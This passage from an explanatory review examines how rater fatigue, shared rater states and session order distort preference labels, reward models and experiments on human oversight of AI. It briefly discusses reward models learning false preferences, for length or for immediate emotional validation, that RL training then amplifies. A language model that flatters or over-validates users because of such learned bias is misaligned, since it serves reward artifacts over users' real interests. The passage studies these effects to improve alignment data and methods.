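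The other pattern is a small lean toward the first answer in pairs about computer code. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average preference was −0.128, about six standard errors from zero. If raters otherwise had no lean, marking 6% of these pairs "Response 1 is better" by default would be enough to produce this average. Wang and colleagues consider the lean low and note that it could also arise if stronger models happened to supply the first answer more often. Plotting the lean against each pair's position in the session would help distinguish these explanations, because the placement of models shouldn't change over a session, while a habit of choosing the first answer might grow.

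More than 6,400 people took part, so each contributed an average of 19 to 32 of the labels for the final pairs, before filtering. People may have shared the work unevenly, as they did on Mechanical Turk, so some may have labeled enough to get tired even though the average is low.

### Random errors in a reward model

As already described, random errors shrink the reward differences that a model learns. If a share *p* of people prefer an answer and errors flip a share *e* of the labels, the share of labels that favor the answer is

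observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

When 10% of labels flip, a 75% preference becomes 70%, and the learned reward difference falls from 1.10 to 0.85. The same error rate shrinks strong preferences more than weak ones.

| True preference | Reward difference | Preference after 10% flips | Reward difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 54% | 0.16 | 20% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 70% | 0.85 | 23% |
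| 95% | 2.94 | 86% | 1.82 | 38% |

If 10% of preference labels are wrong at random, the learned reward difference between two answers cannot exceed 2.20, however strongly people prefer one of them. The reward model would therefore underestimate the gap between a safe answer and a plainly dangerous one more than the gap between two writing styles.

A realistic decline would do less damage than this. A five-point drop in accuracy in the second half of every session would add errors to about 2.5% of all labels. For a 75% preference, the learned reward difference would then shrink by 6%, from 1.10 to 1.03.

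The damage could still concentrate on one topic. If an employer always puts safety questions at the end of a shift, most of the additional errors fall on those questions, and the reward model learns weaker preferences about safety than about other topics. Randomizing the question order for each rater spreads the errors across all topics.

### Shifts that many tired raters share

To describe a lean that many raters share, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let an answer's reward *r* depend on the rater's state *s*, such as rested or tired. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model, a rater in that state prefers answer A to answer B with probability

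P(A over B, in state s) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

where σ turns a reward difference into a probability, as in the ordinary model. A dataset mixes labels from people in many states. The reward model doesn't know who was in which state, so it fits the average:

P(A over B, in the data) = average of P(A over B, in state s) over all states

Suppose two answers are equally good but A is longer. Rested raters choose each half the time. Tired raters favor the longer answer by a reward difference of 0.4, so they choose A 60% of the time. If half the labels come from tired raters, A wins 55% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns a difference of 0.20 in favor of the longer answer.

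Collecting more labels under the same conditions or taking a majority vote would not remove this false preference. With three independent raters per pair, A wins 57.5% of the majority votes instead of 55%, and the learned difference rises from 0.20 to 0.30. A true 75% preference rises to 84%, which increases its learned difference by about the same factor. The false preference for length therefore stays about as large relative to the real ones.

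Training can then enlarge the effect. Developers usually train a language model to earn high rewards while a penalty, here called λ, keeps it close to its starting version. At the ideal end point of this training, a false reward difference Δr multiplies the odds that the model writes A instead of B by

e^(Δr / λ)

A difference of 0.20 raises the odds by 22% when λ is 1 and about sevenfold when λ is 0.1. Real training may stop well short of that point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that the size of the effect depends on how the reward varies across all the answers a model might give.

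The usual test of a reward model may not reveal the problem. Developers check how often the model predicts human choices that they held back from training. If those choices came from the same mixture of rested and tired raters, a model that always picks the longer of two equally good answers scores 55%, while an unbiased one scores 50%, so the biased model looks better. Testing only on labels from rested raters would remove this advantage, but the developer would need to know which labels those are.

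Shared conditions also make bias in the ratings harder to measure. Raters who work for the same vendor on the same schedule may give similar ratings, so each additional rater provides less new information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200 would provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters if the correlation within a group were 0.1. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, so the calculation is only an illustration.

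Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's whole account is also an untested hypothesis, for which they propose an audit. Their planned pilot study would compare how three successive versions of one language model answer 200 prompts, to see whether the later versions offer more immediate emotional validation. They acknowledge that even a clear difference would not show that strained raters caused it, because each stage of training also changed the data and the method. Records of individual raters would give a direct test. They say the hypothesis loses support if labels don't drift within sessions, or if the drift disappears after accounting for topic, model version and changes in the instructions.

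### What inconsistent annotators show

Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence that the choice of annotators can affect the final labels. They divided the annotators of PluriHarms, a dataset where 100 people rated how harmful prompts are, into a more consistent and a less consistent half. They report that removing the less consistent half flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts.

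The true share of flipped verdicts may be lower than the headline figure. In its appendix, PluriHarms repeatedly draws five annotators and finds that verdicts on 17 of its 150 prompts (11.3%) flip when only consistent annotators are used, and 11 flip when only inconsistent ones are used. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which suggests that the headline figure may combine both comparisons. Some close verdicts would also flip if half the annotators were removed at random, and the paper gives no such baseline.

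Either way, the flips are not evidence of fatigue, because the measure of inconsistency doesn't involve time. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, it is

inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected from random sets of the same annotator's ratings

A value well below 1 means the person rates prompts on the same theme alike, while a value near 1 means the theme makes no difference to the ratings. Someone could score near 1 because they grew tired halfway through or because they never had a settled view. A careful rater can also score high if a theme includes prompts that deserve very different ratings, such as a question about how locks work and a plan for a burglary.

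These scores seem to depend more on the theme than on the annotator. In a model that Ghafouri and colleagues fitted to them, differences between themes accounted for about half of the unexplained variance, and stable differences between annotators for about 11%. Testing for fatigue would require calculating each person's inconsistency separately for early and late ratings, using prompts of similar severity in both halves.

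Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain all the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. This makes general carelessness less likely, but annotators could still have become less careful later on, or only on the harder items.

Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs that they counted as inconsistent had identical answers, and in 44 of those the answers also came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs the answers differed, so some of the differences in score may be reasonable. The 44 pairs are a better test of consistency, but they are too few to show a trend with position. They also include only changed scores, and a study of decline would need the unchanged ones as well, to see whether the share of changed scores rises during a session.

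Ghafouri and colleagues recommend having each annotator label 5 to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in different sessions. In their example, 500 repeats in a project of 10,000 labels would add only $250 to a budget of $5,000.

Repeating items in a different session shows whether a judgment is stable over days, which helps identify people without a settled preference. To measure decline within a session, an employer would need to show some items twice early in the session and others twice late. With the 500 repeats split between these two groups, a researcher could detect a fall in self-agreement from 68% to about 56%. Detecting a smaller fall would require more repeats, perhaps collected over several projects.

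### Experiments with and without AI help

Time on task can also distort experiments on human oversight of AI, such as tests of whether an AI assistant helps people answer hard questions. Suppose people get 70% of the questions right without help, the assistant truly adds five points, and accuracy falls by three points in the second half of the session, with or without the assistant.

| Order of work | Without help | With help | Measured gain |
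|---|---|---|---|
| Without help first | 70% | 72% | 2 points |
| With help first | 67% | 75% | 8 points |
| Half the participants in each order | 68.5% | 73.5% | 5 points |

If help raises scores by five points but scores fall by three points in the second half, an experiment in which everyone works without help first would measure a gain of only two points, less than half of the true gain. If practice instead raised scores by three points in the second half, the measured gain would be eight. Assigning half the participants to each order removes the bias and also makes it possible to measure the drift. With the three-point decline, the measured gain would be two points in the group that works without help first and eight in the other group. Half the difference, (8 − 2) / 2 = 3 points, is the size of the decline.

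This correction assumes that the decline is the same in both orders. An assistant may make the first half less tiring, so people who start with help lose only one point afterwards. Their measured gain would then be six points, and the average of the two groups would be four. Long breaks between the halves, or sessions on separate days, would reduce this remaining bias.

Assigning each person to only one condition removes order effects, but not all effects of time. Reading an assistant's arguments takes longer than answering alone. If 30 questions take an hour with help and half an hour without, and accuracy falls by three points per hour, the average answer comes 15 minutes later in the session with help, which lowers the measured gain by 0.75 points. The lower figure may be the right one for an employer who wants to know how people perform in practice, but a researcher who wants to know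 whether the assistant's arguments are useful should separate their effect from the effect of time.

The same reasoning applies to studies that compare labeling formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev found slightly higher agreement on scores for single answers than on direct comparisons (weighted kappa of 0.48 against 0.43), and concluded that direct comparisons offer no evident advantage in quality. They reshuffled the items between formats so that no item always came late. But if all the students had done the formats in the same order, shuffling the items would not have separated the effect of the format from practice or boredom. Under the two-label model, which fits these graded scores only roughly, a change of about two points in accuracy would produce a gap of that size.

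*Bias in the Loop* controls for order but cannot measure drift. Its participants checked suggested carbon emission figures against ten tables from company reports. Everyone started with the same three tables, then saw the other seven in random order. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different working conditions and calculated accuracy only from the last seven tables, so position shouldn't bias the comparison between conditions.

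The study does not report accuracy by position because the software did not save the random order. The researchers suggest that participants paid consistent attention throughout, partly because errors in the first three suggestions didn't affect their later work. But attention could have declined even if those early errors had no effect. A decline common to all conditions would not change the comparison between them.

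Participants took 71 seconds per table on the first three tables and 48 on the rest. Since the first three tables were always the same, this difference may be due to practice, fatigue or the tables themselves. At these speeds, all ten tables took about nine minutes, and the researchers acknowledge that the task may have been too short to show fatigue.

Saving the order of the tables would have made the study an unusually precise test of early changes in accuracy. Each of the 2,784 participants judged seven tables in random order, giving almost 19,500 judgments that could be checked against known correct figures. Comparing each person's first three judgments with their last three could have detected a change of about two percentage points. It could also have shown which errors people began to overlook. Participants caught 82% of wrongly copied numbers but only 31% of errors that required them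 to apply the rules for counting emissions, so a loss of care might have affected one kind much more than the other.
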